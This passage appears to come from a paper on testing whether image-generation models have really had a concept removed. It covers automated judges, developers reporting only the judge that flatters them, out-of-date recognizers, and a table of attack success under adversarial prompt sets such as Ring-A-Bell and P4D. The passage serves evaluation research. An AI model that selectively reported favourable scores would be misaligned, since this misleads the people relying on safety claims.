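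Letting a language model supply the reference judgments as well would save money, but nobody could then discover the likenesses that the model overlooks in a removal test. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2025) advises against the practice in the evaluation of search engines, where the reference judgments identify which documents answer a query.

**Comparability.** If every team chooses its own judges, readers can no longer compare results across papers, although NudeNet scores are already hard to compare. To help, a team can report a familiar judge's score as a second score and keep its outputs so that others can rescore them.

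Human checks could make results easier to compare. Two teams with different judges can both estimate how often people see the target, and their estimates measure the same thing if the prompts and human criteria match. The judges then affect only how precise each estimate is.

**Picking the flattering judge.** Using several judges gives a developer more scores to choose from. The paper by Kil and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They compared EBSG with a combination of two other methods, SAFREE and SGF, and scored the same images with both judges:

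| Attack prompts | SAFREE + SGF, NudeNet | EBSG, NudeNet | SAFREE + SGF, Qwen3-VL | EBSG, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiff | 1.4% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 1.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| MMA | 12.5% | 42.5% | 18.6% | 15.4% |
| P4D | 6.0% | 9.3% | 25.8% | 2.6% |

The combination has the lower rate on all four sets of prompts when NudeNet is the judge, but EBSG does when Qwen3-VL is. The developers of either method could therefore claim a clear win by reporting only the judge that favors it. Kil and colleagues use Qwen3-VL, which favors their own method, for their main results, but they publish both sets of scores and warn that the rankings alone do not show which judge is right.

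The risk grows with the number of judges. If a poor edit has a 30% chance of passing any one judge, and the judges' errors are independent, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five. Naming the judges and the combining rule in advance prevents the developer from choosing them after seeing the results, provided the developer publishes every score. Having an outside tester pick the unseen judge gives further protection. Neither measure helps if the developer privately runs the whole test several times and publishes only the run that went well, so the plan needs a public date.

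**Judges that go out of date.** Wei and colleagues conclude that much of the privacy reported for earlier de-identification methods reflects testing against a single, often outdated, recognizer. Since recognizers keep improving, a certificate should state its date, the exact version of every judge, and when the test will be repeated.

Old judges can change as well. *Reliability without Validity* points out that companies update the language models they host, and the software that runs them, without changing the models' names. A developer who repeats a test six months later may get a different score from what appears to be the same judge. Testers can avoid this problem by using a judge they can download and store. With a hosted judge, they can keep a fixed set of human-labelled outputs and have the judge label them again before each test to see whether its verdicts have changed.

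Keeping the edited model's outputs lets a tester try a new recognizer without generating the images again. But if a private person may still be recognizable in the images, keeping them puts that person at risk. The tester should restrict access to them and delete them if the person asks, even though this makes later checks harder.

A company that hosts a model can edit it again if a new judge detects the target in outputs that earlier judges passed. A developer who has released the weights cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the initial test for a model whose weights will be released should use stricter limits and more varied judges.
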